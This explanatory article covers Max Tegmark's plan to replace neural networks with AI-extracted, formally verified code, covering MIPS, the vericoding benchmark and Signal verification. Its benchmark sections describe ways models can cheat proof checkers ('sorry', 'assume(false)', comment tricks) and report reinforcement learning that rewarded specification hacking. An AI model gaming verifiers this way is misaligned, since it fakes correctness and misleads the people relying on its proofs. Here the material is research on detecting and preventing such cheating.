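# Max Tegmark's strategy for safe AI: turning what neural networks learn into verified code

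## Tegmark's argument for deploying proven code instead of neural networks

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on the safety of artificial intelligence. He argues that people should use the most powerful neural networks to make discoveries, but not deploy the networks themselves. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. The trained network is usually a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but don't understand how it produces them. Under Tegmark's plan, engineers would turn what a network has learned into ordinary software, and run that software only if it came with a machine-checked proof that it does what a human asked for.

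In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) explained the plan with an analogy. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him on board to steer. People would ask him to code the algorithm, and then they would verify the code.

According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark spent roughly his first 25 years as a researcher on cosmology and quantum information, and is now mainly interested in the physics of intelligence, in both brains and machines. His research group, the Tegmark AI Safety Group, focuses on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's weights and internal activity to learn how it computes its outputs. The group also works with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), which builds open-source tools for proving software correct and is applying them to the messaging app Signal.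 A job notice that Helia posted for BAIF describes the core idea as deploying "AI-written verified code" in place of untrusted neural networks.

Tegmark campaigns through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded. FLI's *Our people* page lists him as Founder and Chair, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre as President and CEO. But older pages call Tegmark the president, and Fortune (2025) still did in December of that year.

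### From "Intelligible Intelligence" to "Provably Safe Systems"

On 18 July 2018 Tegmark gave an invited talk, "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence", at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. According to one attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he began with trust, saying that people will struggle to steer an AI they do not understand. He also explained why neural networks get the right answers even though there are vastly more mathematical functions than networks to approximate them. He said that nature uses only a tiny subset of all possible functions, and rather simple ones, so a network has far less to approximate. If that is right, what a network learns may be simple enough for someone to write down.

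The Templeton World Charity Foundation's two-year research grant, *Intelligible Intelligence*, began five days after the talk. Its stated core task was to develop an algorithm for transforming neural networks into "maximally simple traditional computer code" that people could read or verification tools could analyse. The main idea was already there in 2018, though the applications were modest, such as tools that compute "risk scores" and recommend probation.

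In *Max Tegmark*, his undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark says his group aims to replace black-box networks with "intelligible intelligence". He adds that he would trust a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only if he could prove it beneficial, "since no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible".

Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published the full argument in *Provably Safe Systems* in September 2023. They trace their approach to the Stockholm talk and to a 2013 paper by Omohundro, who had been thinking independently about safe autonomous systems.

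### What it means to prove a program correct

Here is a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
larger(a, b):
    if a >= b: return a
    else:      return b
```

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. For this program, it could require that the result be at least a, at least b, and equal to either a or b. Without the last requirement, a program that always returned the biggest number the computer can store would qualify.

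Testing cannot establish whether the program meets its specification on every input, because two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, more than 10³⁸, which is too many to try. Formal verification means proving that the program meets its specification on every input and having a proof checker, a small program, check that each step of the proof is valid. The proof here needs only two cases. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to a. If a is smaller than b, the program returns b, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to b.

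Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to George Necula's 1998 thesis. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so it does not need to trust whoever produced the code (*BlockCert*, 2025).

Specifications for real software are similar but longer. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, showed one for a function in a cryptography library. The function handles numbers so large that it stores each as five 64-bit pieces, and its programmers optimised it for speed, so it is hard to check by eye. The specification requires that the five output pieces and the output as a whole stay within set bounds, and that the output leave the same remainder as the input when divided by a fixed number p.

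### Learning and running

Tegmark's strategy uses neural networks, even though the goal is ordinary code, because networks are extremely good at learning. He and Omohundro think networks learn well because they are differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight produces a small, predictable change in the error. Calculus therefore gives the direction in which to adjust every weight.

A network with a single weight w can show how training works. Suppose it outputs w times its input and has to learn doubling. For the input 3 the right answer is 6, so with w = 1 the network is wrong by 3, and the squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −18, so increasing w will reduce the error. Training multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and moves w in the opposite direction, from 1 to 1.9. The squared error drops from 9 to 0.09. Real training does this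 for billions of weights at once.

No comparable method works on the text of a program. Changing one character of a Python script will probably make it crash or do something unrelated, and you can't tell from the failure which character to try next. The search has to jump between separate programs in an exponentially large space. The paper's slogan is therefore that the power of neural networks comes from their "differentiability", not their "inscrutability".

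Once the single weight has settled at 2, though, the network is no longer needed, because anyone can read off the weight and write `return 2*x` instead. Tegmark and Omohundro think something like this holds in general. They see a trained network as one massively parallel way of computing among many, and think traditional software can run about as efficiently on the same kind of chips. They expect the code to perform as well as the network it replaces, and possibly better.

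The paper offers thin evidence for the gain. It cites a finding that neural networks do worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation, which means filling in values between known data points when there are only a few variables, but people already had good algorithms for that. For chatbots and translation, the paper says, networks outperform anything humans know how to code.

The argument also has a gap, because replacing a neural network with code only helps if the network contains an algorithm compact enough to state. A programmer could copy all the weights of a language model into a Python script that multiplies the same matrices, and the result would technically be traditional software but exactly as opaque as before. Tegmark's 2018 point about the simplicity of nature is one reason to hope that networks do contain compact algorithms. Tegmark (2023) gave another in *Provably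 Safe AI*, an earlier talk with the same title as the 2025 one, where he predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model will turn out to store facts. If he is right, engineers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that holds the algorithms.

### Four tasks, and who does them

Tegmark and Omohundro break the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks:

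1. discover the algorithms and knowledge,
2. write the specification,
3. write code that meets it,
4. prove that the code meets it.

Humans traditionally did all of this. Machine learning now beats them at discovery for many tasks, but what it discovers is hidden in a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specification, with AI helping to make sure they don't leave out any desirable property. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" would be hard to formalise, and suggest starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

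They want AI to take over coding and proving because people are so slow at them. Programmers have proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort". Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates part of the work but still needs hints in complex cases, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. BAIF divides the labour in much the same way today. In Tegmark's slides from April 2026, humans write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Humans still look over the proofs for readability and performance.

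The paper describes two ways to get the code. One is for an AI to write it. Human brains are also black boxes, but a physicist who can predict how a ball will fall can also express the rule in symbols and turn it into a program. Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, calls it self-export when an AI system does this with what it has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence (AGI) before it can write out all of its own knowledge, because humans are the only species that does this fairly well. Some researchers think a safety method that works only once AGI exists would come too late.

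To extract what a trained network has learned, a second AI with full access to the network works out its algorithm and rewrites it as ordinary code, so the network doesn't need to be able to explain itself. The paper calls this "artificial neuroscience". It has a big advantage over biological neuroscience because the investigator can read every neuron's activity and the strength of every connection. By the end of 2023, Tegmark's group had an automated version that worked on a network that adds binary numbers.

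Tegmark has since put more weight on self-export, which, according to the 2023 paper, might become possible too late. In his 2023 talk, he suggested trying extraction if AI was not yet powerful enough to write the desired tool directly. By 2025 he conjectured that self-export gets easier as networks become more intelligent, and in September 2026 he called it "the ultimate interpretability challenge".

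### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

Under the plan, people would rely on code and proofs from a system they do not trust, and both may be far too long for anyone to read. Tegmark answers in both talks that it is much easier to confirm that something is a needle than to find one in a haystack.

A formal proof is a string of symbols. Finding a valid one can be very hard because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but checking a given string is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Metamath, a language for writing out mathematical proofs in full, which has a checker that takes 300 lines of Python (Tegmark said 350 in one talk) and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. According to Metamath's documentation, such checkers only verify the proof as stated and make no logical inferences of their own. Even 300 lines could hide a bug, so Metamath's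 users run several checkers written by different people in different languages, a precaution mentioned in the notes to Levien's checker, *mmverify.py*.

The checker therefore rejects an invalid step no matter how clever or dishonest the proof's author is. This is why the 2023 paper allows AI to write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. The figure of 300 lines, however, applies to Metamath. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for the programming language Rust, leave much of the work to a large automated solver, so their users have to trust much more software.

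The remaining problem is the search, which according to the paper can be much faster if the proof is split into parts. Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and uses an alphabet of two symbols. A blind search may have to go through 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the first 20 symbols establish an intermediate statement and the last 20 build on it, searching for the halves separately takes at most 2 × 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million. (The paper writes this as 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ against 2²ⁿ; here n is 20.) At a million candidates per second, going through them all takes about two seconds instead of nearly 13 days.

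Splitting a proof requires guessing the intermediate statement, but with these numbers a searcher could guess wrong about half a million times before splitting stopped being worthwhile. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at this sort of guessing. They point out that good programmers already have an informal argument for why their code works, and build large programs out of small functions that a prover can handle one at a time. Recent progress also supported their expectation. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. Those were mathematical theorems, though, and Tegmark and Omohundro were forecasting that the progress would extend to proofs about large programs.

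### Fine-tuning, and what interpretability is for

Much AI safety work instead keeps the neural network and trains it further until its behaviour fits human preferences. A common technique builds a model of those preferences and uses it to tune the network. Tegmark and Omohundro call this valuable but "inadequate for human safety". Fine-tuning makes bad behaviour rarer, but an adversary can exploit the cases that remain. They quote a theoretical result from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that any process that weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it altogether is unsafe against hostile prompts.

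They also say it isn't enough for the leading companies to be careful. When Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week, and an anonymous hacker turned an open-source model into "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity. This is a fair point, but it also counts against their own proposal, because proven code doesn't stop anyone from running an unproven network on their own machine. To prevent that, they have to add hardware that won't run any program without a proof.

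They want the same certainty from interpretability. The paper and the Tegmark AI Safety Group's website list three goals in rising order of ambition: to diagnose, improve and guarantee trustworthiness. Tegmark's group has found where the language model Llama 2 represents whether a sentence is true, which might help with diagnosis. A guarantee would require extracting the learned algorithm from the network and rebuilding it in a form that a verifier can check.

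Researchers can already prove some properties of a neural network without rewriting it. *BlockCert* mentions tools such as Reluplex and Marabou, which can prove, for example, that small changes to the input will not disrupt a network's output. These tools work on moderately sized models and usually treat the network as a single unit. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inside of a language model is "far too messy" to verify easily, so they expect that powerful proof-carrying code will generally not be a neural network.

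## Extracting a learned algorithm from a neural network

In February 2024, Tegmark's group published its main test of extraction, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al.). The group trained small networks on simple tasks, such as adding two binary numbers, then used software to work out what each network had learned and write it in Python. The method, called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), does not require a human to look inside the network.

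MIPS works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. Two equations describe such a network:

```
h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

Here x_i is the i-th item of the input, h_i is the memory after reading it (the hidden state), and y_i is the output. The function f updates the memory, and g computes the output from it. Both are small neural networks, so extracting the algorithm means finding readable formulas for f and g.

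### How MIPS turns weights into code

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, because a small one should be easier to read. Since there are over 75 million combinations of sizes, it moves up through them in jumps, training five networks at each, until one gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. Then it searches back down for a smaller network that still does. A hidden state of two numbers was enough for binary addition. The search chose k + 1 numbers for the task of repeating the item from k steps earlier, just enough to store the current item and the k before it.

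Even the smallest network has weights that look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. If the hidden state is a single number, you can double it everywhere and halve the weights that compute the output from it, and no output will change. With a longer hidden state, you can multiply it by any invertible matrix A if you adjust the weights to match. If f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, then W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and the weights that compute the output from the hidden state get multiplied by A⁻¹. MIPS picks an A that makes W as close to diagonal as it can, so that the numbers in the hidden state interact as little as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

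The simplification can change the code a lot. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers it had read. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a program full of lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program moved each number through five variables in turn and output their sum, `a+b+c+d+e`.

Next, MIPS records the hidden states that occur when the network runs. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of them and found four tight clusters. A pair of bits has four possible values, so each cluster can stand for one of them. The right labelling isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries all 24 possibilities and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. When a task involves whole numbers, the hidden states tend to lie on a stretched and shifted grid. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace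 each point with its value of k.

At this point f and g are lookup tables. The adder's table for f has 16 rows, because there are two bits of memory and two bits of input. The last step is to find short formulas that reproduce the tables. For bits, MIPS compares a few standard ways of writing a logical function. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and, if that fails, searches all formulas of up to six symbols.

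### Binary addition by hand

The network reads the two numbers from right to left, one column at a time. Call the two digits in the current column c and d, and the two bits of memory a and b. MIPS found these formulas:

```
new a = b XOR c XOR d
new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The output at each step is a, and b turns out to be the carry. To add 011 and 001, or 3 + 1, start with both memory bits at 0:

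| Column | c | d | Old b | b + c + d | New a (output) | New b (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Writing the output bits from right to left gives 100, which is 4. The old value of a appears in neither formula. The network keeps a in memory only because g can't read anything outside memory.

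This is the method children learn at school, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder. Nobody told the network or MIPS about carrying.

### Proving the adder correct

In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark said that his group had put the extracted program into Dafny and proved that it correctly adds "any numbers whatsoever", including ones not in the training set. But the proof that Michaud and colleagues published covers only numbers of exactly ten bits. There are about a million pairs of such numbers (2²⁰), so an ordinary computer could test them all. People also had to translate the program from Python into Dafny and annotate it by hand.

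The wider claim is still right, and the proof is short. After i columns, the output bits so far, read as a number, plus b × 2ⁱ, equal the sum of the last i digits of the two inputs. This is a loop invariant. It holds at the start, when everything is 0. Each new column preserves it, because b + c + d always equals the new a plus twice the new b. In the example, after two columns the output is 00 and the carry is 1, and 0 + 1 × 2² is indeed 3 + 1. So the program is correct for numbers of any length, as long as it keeps the last carry as an extra digit. (The published version drops it, so 1023 + 1 comes out as 0, as it also does in Dafny's ten-bit arithmetic.)

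Proving the adder correct requires knowing what a sum is but not how the network finds it, so the proof isn't circular. The Dafny specification turns both bit strings into numbers, adds them with Dafny's built-in `+`, and requires the program's result to match. It doesn't mention carrying, so a program that added by counting upwards one step at a time would also meet it.

A detailed description of the right answer can end up repeating the program. One condition in the published Dafny code does this by spelling out the carry rule digit by digit. Proving this condition alone would show little more than that the program follows its own method. The proof is worth having because it also covers the other condition, the one with the `+`.

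Addition is also a favourable case, because Dafny already had a trusted `+` to compare with. Extraction would be most valuable for skills that people can't program, and for some of those, like translation, nobody can state formally what a right answer is. The approach fits tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to describe. In sorting, to take a simple example, the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order, whatever method the program uses.

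### The benchmark and the failures

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, including binary addition, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed.

GPT-4 Turbo saw a pair of ten-item lists, an input and its output, and had three attempts to guess the rule, whereas each network MIPS analyzed had trained on 4,096 examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps, or more than 40 million examples. Michaud and colleagues said their benchmark could show only that MIPS solves some tasks a language model doesn't, not that MIPS is better. In the journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), they present the work as a proof of principle that fully automatic extraction is "not impossible".

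They had also excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. So 32 out of 62 is the success rate for extracting a program from a network that already gets everything right. The chance of getting a program from a new task would be lower.

MIPS failed for two main reasons. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy. On one task, which was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, the lookup table had a few wrong integers. A person could guess the intended formula from the table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every row. In other cases, such as reporting the most common number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states, so there were no clusters to label.

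Michaud and colleagues considered many of the failures near misses and expected better training to fix some of them. But small changes to a task were enough to make MIPS fail. It could extract addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, even though these are nearly the same algorithms with more digits.

Some of the steps are also hard to scale up. Trying every labelling of the clusters is easy for two bits, but three bits make eight clusters with 40,320 possible labellings, and four bits make 16 clusters with about 21 trillion. The hidden state of a language model has thousands of dimensions.

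### What language models look like inside

Most language models are transformers, which process all the words of a text in parallel and use components called attention heads to move information between them. A transformer usually represents far more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition, and it means there may be no simple set of variables to extract.

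Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoided the problem by building a transformer in which each variable has its own slot. An attention head can only copy a value from one earlier position, and each small arithmetic unit typically takes just two inputs. The choices of what to copy and which inputs to use start as soft mixtures and gradually become definite during training. Ordinary formula-finding software can then recover the code. One network that had learned the XOR of two successive bits yielded x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for 0s and 1s.

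This method matched MIPS on 20 of the 21 tasks in the comparison that MIPS had solved perfectly, and it also handled physics tasks with continuous quantities. The exception was binary addition, where the extracted program scored 0.99. That score would be excellent for most purposes, but a program that makes errors cannot be proved correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some power, and that passing information along a sequence may take more layers as the sequence gets longer. Binary addition requires passing carries along the sequence, which may explain the lower score. The method works only on networks built for it, which excludes existing language models.

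Tegmark's group has found some readable structure in ordinary language models. Llama 2 has a representation of truth, and it also stores what Tegmark called "the whole map of the world" in the 2023 talk. A map is a set of facts, so finding one fits his idea of separating facts from algorithms.

Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, reported that large language models use circular representations for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, and a network can compute this by rotating a point a third of the way round a circle. A programmer could easily write this as code, but MIPS looks only for bits and integer grids, so it would need a new step to recognise a circle.

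Tegmark argued in September 2026 that symmetry and geometric structure emerge in networks because they help the networks generalize, meaning get the right answer on new inputs. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) provides evidence for this. As the networks in its experiments came to respect the symmetry of a task, they began to generalize, and their internal representations settled into a closed helix. If this holds widely, it would help extraction, since the networks that generalize best would also have a compact structure to find. But the experiments used tasks with strict rules, and much of what a language model does may have no comparable symmetry.

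Other results from the group suggest that language models don't divide into separate parts the way programs do. Lad (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, removed or swapped whole layers of language models and found that accuracy stayed high. Very few programs would still work if their lines were deleted or reordered. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, a list of his papers, includes one from 2025 on the "nonlocality" of network skills. If a skill is spread across the whole network, engineers can't just cut out the part that holds the algorithm and leave the facts behind.

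*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Tegmark co-wrote, takes a similar view. Individual neurons and attention heads often carry several meanings, so they are not the natural units of a network's algorithm, and the field still has a long way to go. One popular tool for finding better units is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. But Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) pointed out that there is no ground truth for which concepts a language model uses, so there is little evidence that these tools find the right features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) says that the field doesn't even have a precise definition of a valid interpretation.

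When there is a specification, it matters less for Tegmark's purposes whether the extracted code works the way the network did. If an extracted adder provably adds, it makes no difference how the network added. Without a specification, the only way to judge the extracted code is by how closely it matches the network.

### Replacing attention heads with programs

The most direct attempt to put code inside real language models came from another group at MIT. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used Python programs in place of attention heads in existing models, the largest of which had about three billion parameters. For each word in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the words it draws information from. Hayes and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's strongest weights on some simple stories and asked it for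 a Python function that would predict the weights from the text alone. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

They scored each program by how much its predicted attention weights overlapped with the real ones. To calculate the overlap, they paired each real weight with its prediction, then divided the sum of the smaller weights in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program predicts 1 and 0. The overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. Many heads scored about this well or better, though a substantial share stayed below 60%. Some of the successes are less interesting because many heads attend mainly to the first word of the text, which a very short program can describe.

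Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. With 30 to 40% of their heads replaced, the models did about as well as before on question-answering tests.

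Language models tolerate damage well, so the programs should be compared with deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On the question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about equally well either way until about half were. The programs therefore capture some of what the heads do, but the figure of 30 to 40% overstates how much, because many of those heads were doing little that the tests could detect.

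The programs also replace only the attention pattern, which is the part that sets which tokens each head attends to. The original weights still determine what each head copies from those tokens and everything the model computes between the attention steps. Even a perfect set of programs would therefore leave most of the model a black box.

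## Having AI write software and prove it correct

Extracting algorithms from the outside has so far worked on small networks and on small parts of large ones. Tegmark now puts more hope in self-export, where the AI writes the code itself. In his November 2025 talk, he conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He said that cats can't code and that people can put a modest fraction of what they know into languages like Python. He expects AI systems close to superintelligence to be very good at exporting their knowledge this way.

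Cats and people are only two data points, and neither is an artificial network. A lot of human skill is also hard to export, such as recognising a friend's face, which almost everyone can do but hardly anyone could explain in writing. Even if the share of knowledge that networks export does grow, the amount that stays inside could grow too. If a network knows 100 things and exports 20, 80 stay inside. If a later network knows 1,000 things and exports 600, the share has tripled, but 400 stay inside.

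The conjecture also doesn't remove the 2023 worry that self-export might become possible too late. If export works best near superintelligence, someone has to build and run a nearly superintelligent network to get the best code, even though Tegmark's plan is never to deploy such a network.

To export one of its skills as proven code, an AI system has to work out what it knows, write that down as a program, and prove that the program meets a specification. AI systems can already write programs and prove things about very large ones, so the last two steps are unlikely to hold self-export back. In September 2026, Tegmark proposed using this recent progress in AI-powered verification to help with self-export.

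### How vericoding works

Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for having AI write both a program and its proof of correctness from a formal specification. He contrasts it with "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues at BAIF and MIT, including Tegmark, tested how well language models could vericode in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025).

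One of their tasks is the problem that the MIPS adder solved, adding two binary numbers. In simplified form, the specification is:

```
add(v1, v2):
    given:    every digit of v1 and v2 is 0 or 1
    require:  every digit of the result is 0 or 1
    require:  value(result) = value(v1) + value(v2)
```

The model also gets a definition of `value`, but no explanation in English and no hint about carrying. The test then runs as a loop:

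1. A script gives the model the specification, with blanks where the program and the proof should go.
2. The model fills in the blanks, and the script inserts its text into the original file, so the model can't alter the specification.
3. The script searches the text for known ways of cheating and runs Dafny, Verus or Lean on the file.
4. If the file passes both checks, the model has solved the task. If not, the script sends back the error messages and the model tries again.

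For most tasks, each model had five attempts, and for arithmetic with very large numbers it had ten. Between attempts, it could change the program as well as the proof, for example to make the program easier to prove correct.

The search for cheating is necessary because proof languages have commands for leaving work unfinished. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes the verifier accept a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a model that would open a comment in one blank and close it in a later one, which would turn the specification in between into part of the comment, but no model did this.

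### The benchmark results

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues dropped some after quality checks and reported results for 4,006 Lean tasks separately because those tasks had weaker specifications. That left about 6,900 tasks for the main results.

Tegmark's talk gave the success rates as 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, so most tasks got up to 45 attempts. No single model did as well:

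| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Pooling the models is reasonable for measuring what AI could do at the time, because a user could run all nine and keep any answer that passes the proof checker. But it is misleading to compare a pooled result with a single model's. Bursuc and colleagues also tested the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, and reported that success had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The 68% is for Claude 3 Opus alone, while the 96% pools all the newer models. The best single model reached 89%, so the failure rate for one model fell from 32% to 11%, which is still fast progress.

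The models wrote programs easily but had much more trouble proving them correct. Lean was probably hardest because the models had learned it mainly from mathematics, with few examples about code. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after every step, while the models got feedback only when they submitted an attempt. The 62 tasks on very large numbers, which include binary addition, were especially difficult. Together, the nine models solved 48% of them in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

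Better use of feedback helps even when the model stays the same. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, describes a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and repairs them one at a time. On a pilot set from the benchmark, this system had a success rate of 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for sending errors back to the same model. This supports the 2023 argument that splitting a proof makes the search much easier.

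### When the specification is too weak

A script can easily find `sorry`, but a bad specification is harder to catch. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof that it does is valid.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and task source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Language models had translated many of the specifications from one proof language to another, and in Verus this often weakened them. But some of the Lean specifications were already weak in the original sources, so having people write the specifications, as Tegmark wants, doesn't fully solve the problem.

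Specification hacking means satisfying a weak specification without doing what its author intended, and training can make it much worse. Tan used reinforcement learning to train open-source models to write verified Dafny programs. The model writes several candidate solutions to a task, the verifier scores them, and training makes the candidates that beat the group's average more likely. In the first experiments, the verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of this gain came from specification hacking. A trivial program that passes the verifier gets the same reward as a real solution, so training reinforces both.

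Tan then removed tasks with weak or incomplete specifications and let the model retry after seeing the verifier's errors. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different tasks and training, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much hacking there was. The second result is better evidence that the model learned to write verified programs, though some weak specifications may have remained.

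*Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's chief architect, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because reinforcement learning is so good at finding them. Lean guards against this with several independently written checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. The checkers don't help against specification hacking, because the proof is genuine and every checker should accept it.

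Writing a good specification can also be slow. Tan mentions a project to verify a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean. As AI gets faster at proving, writing specifications will make up more of the remaining work.

### From exercises to large programs

Most of the benchmark's tasks require a single function and take fewer than 100 lines to solve. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast was more ambitious because it covered proofs about large programs.

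In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond the results they cited. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI released hundreds more mathematics papers in October, and *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) found that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code.

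Proofs about software have also grown. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean, and the Lean version passed the library's test suite. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The theorem is impressive, but a program that just copied the data would also satisfy it, so the test suite has to rule out such a program.

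The Lean talk also described a proof about Move, a programming language for financial contracts. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help write 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. He estimated the work would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) has been working on curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library used by Signal and the anonymity network Tor. *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, an undated dashboard for BAIF's Verus project, lists 607 functions, of which 84 have specifications and 43 have complete proofs.

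Production code like this is harder than the benchmark exercises. A human expert may need days to verify one function, according to *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026), which announced a talk by BAIF's Theodore Ehrenborg. In preliminary tests, the small model GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs from the dalek project. Tan made a separate benchmark from the same project and also got weak results. Neither test measured what a large team of agents could do.

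### Signal Shot

On 20 April 2026, BAIF and the non-profit that develops Lean announced a challenge called Signal Shot. According to *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026), the aim is to verify both the Signal app and the Signal protocol, the set of rules for encrypting messages. Signal is a partner in the project.

BAIF's slides, which Tegmark presented that day, divide the work into three stages. In the first, some people prove that an abstract description of the protocol protects messages against a modelled attacker. Others use a tool called Aeneas to translate Signal's Rust functions into Lean, and prove that each function works correctly. The second stage connects these two parts to show that the code implements the protocol. The third covers how the software manages conversations and what happens when several protocols work together. Although coding agents can write the proofs,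 BAIF still asked in the slides for volunteers to help with both specifications and proofs for libsignal, Signal's core library.

Google DeepMind took the largest step so far in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using a team of AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal. The proofs cover the handshake that sets up a shared key between two people, and the "ratchet" that keeps changing the key as they talk. They show, for example, that an attacker who steals today's key can't use it to read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after a break-in.

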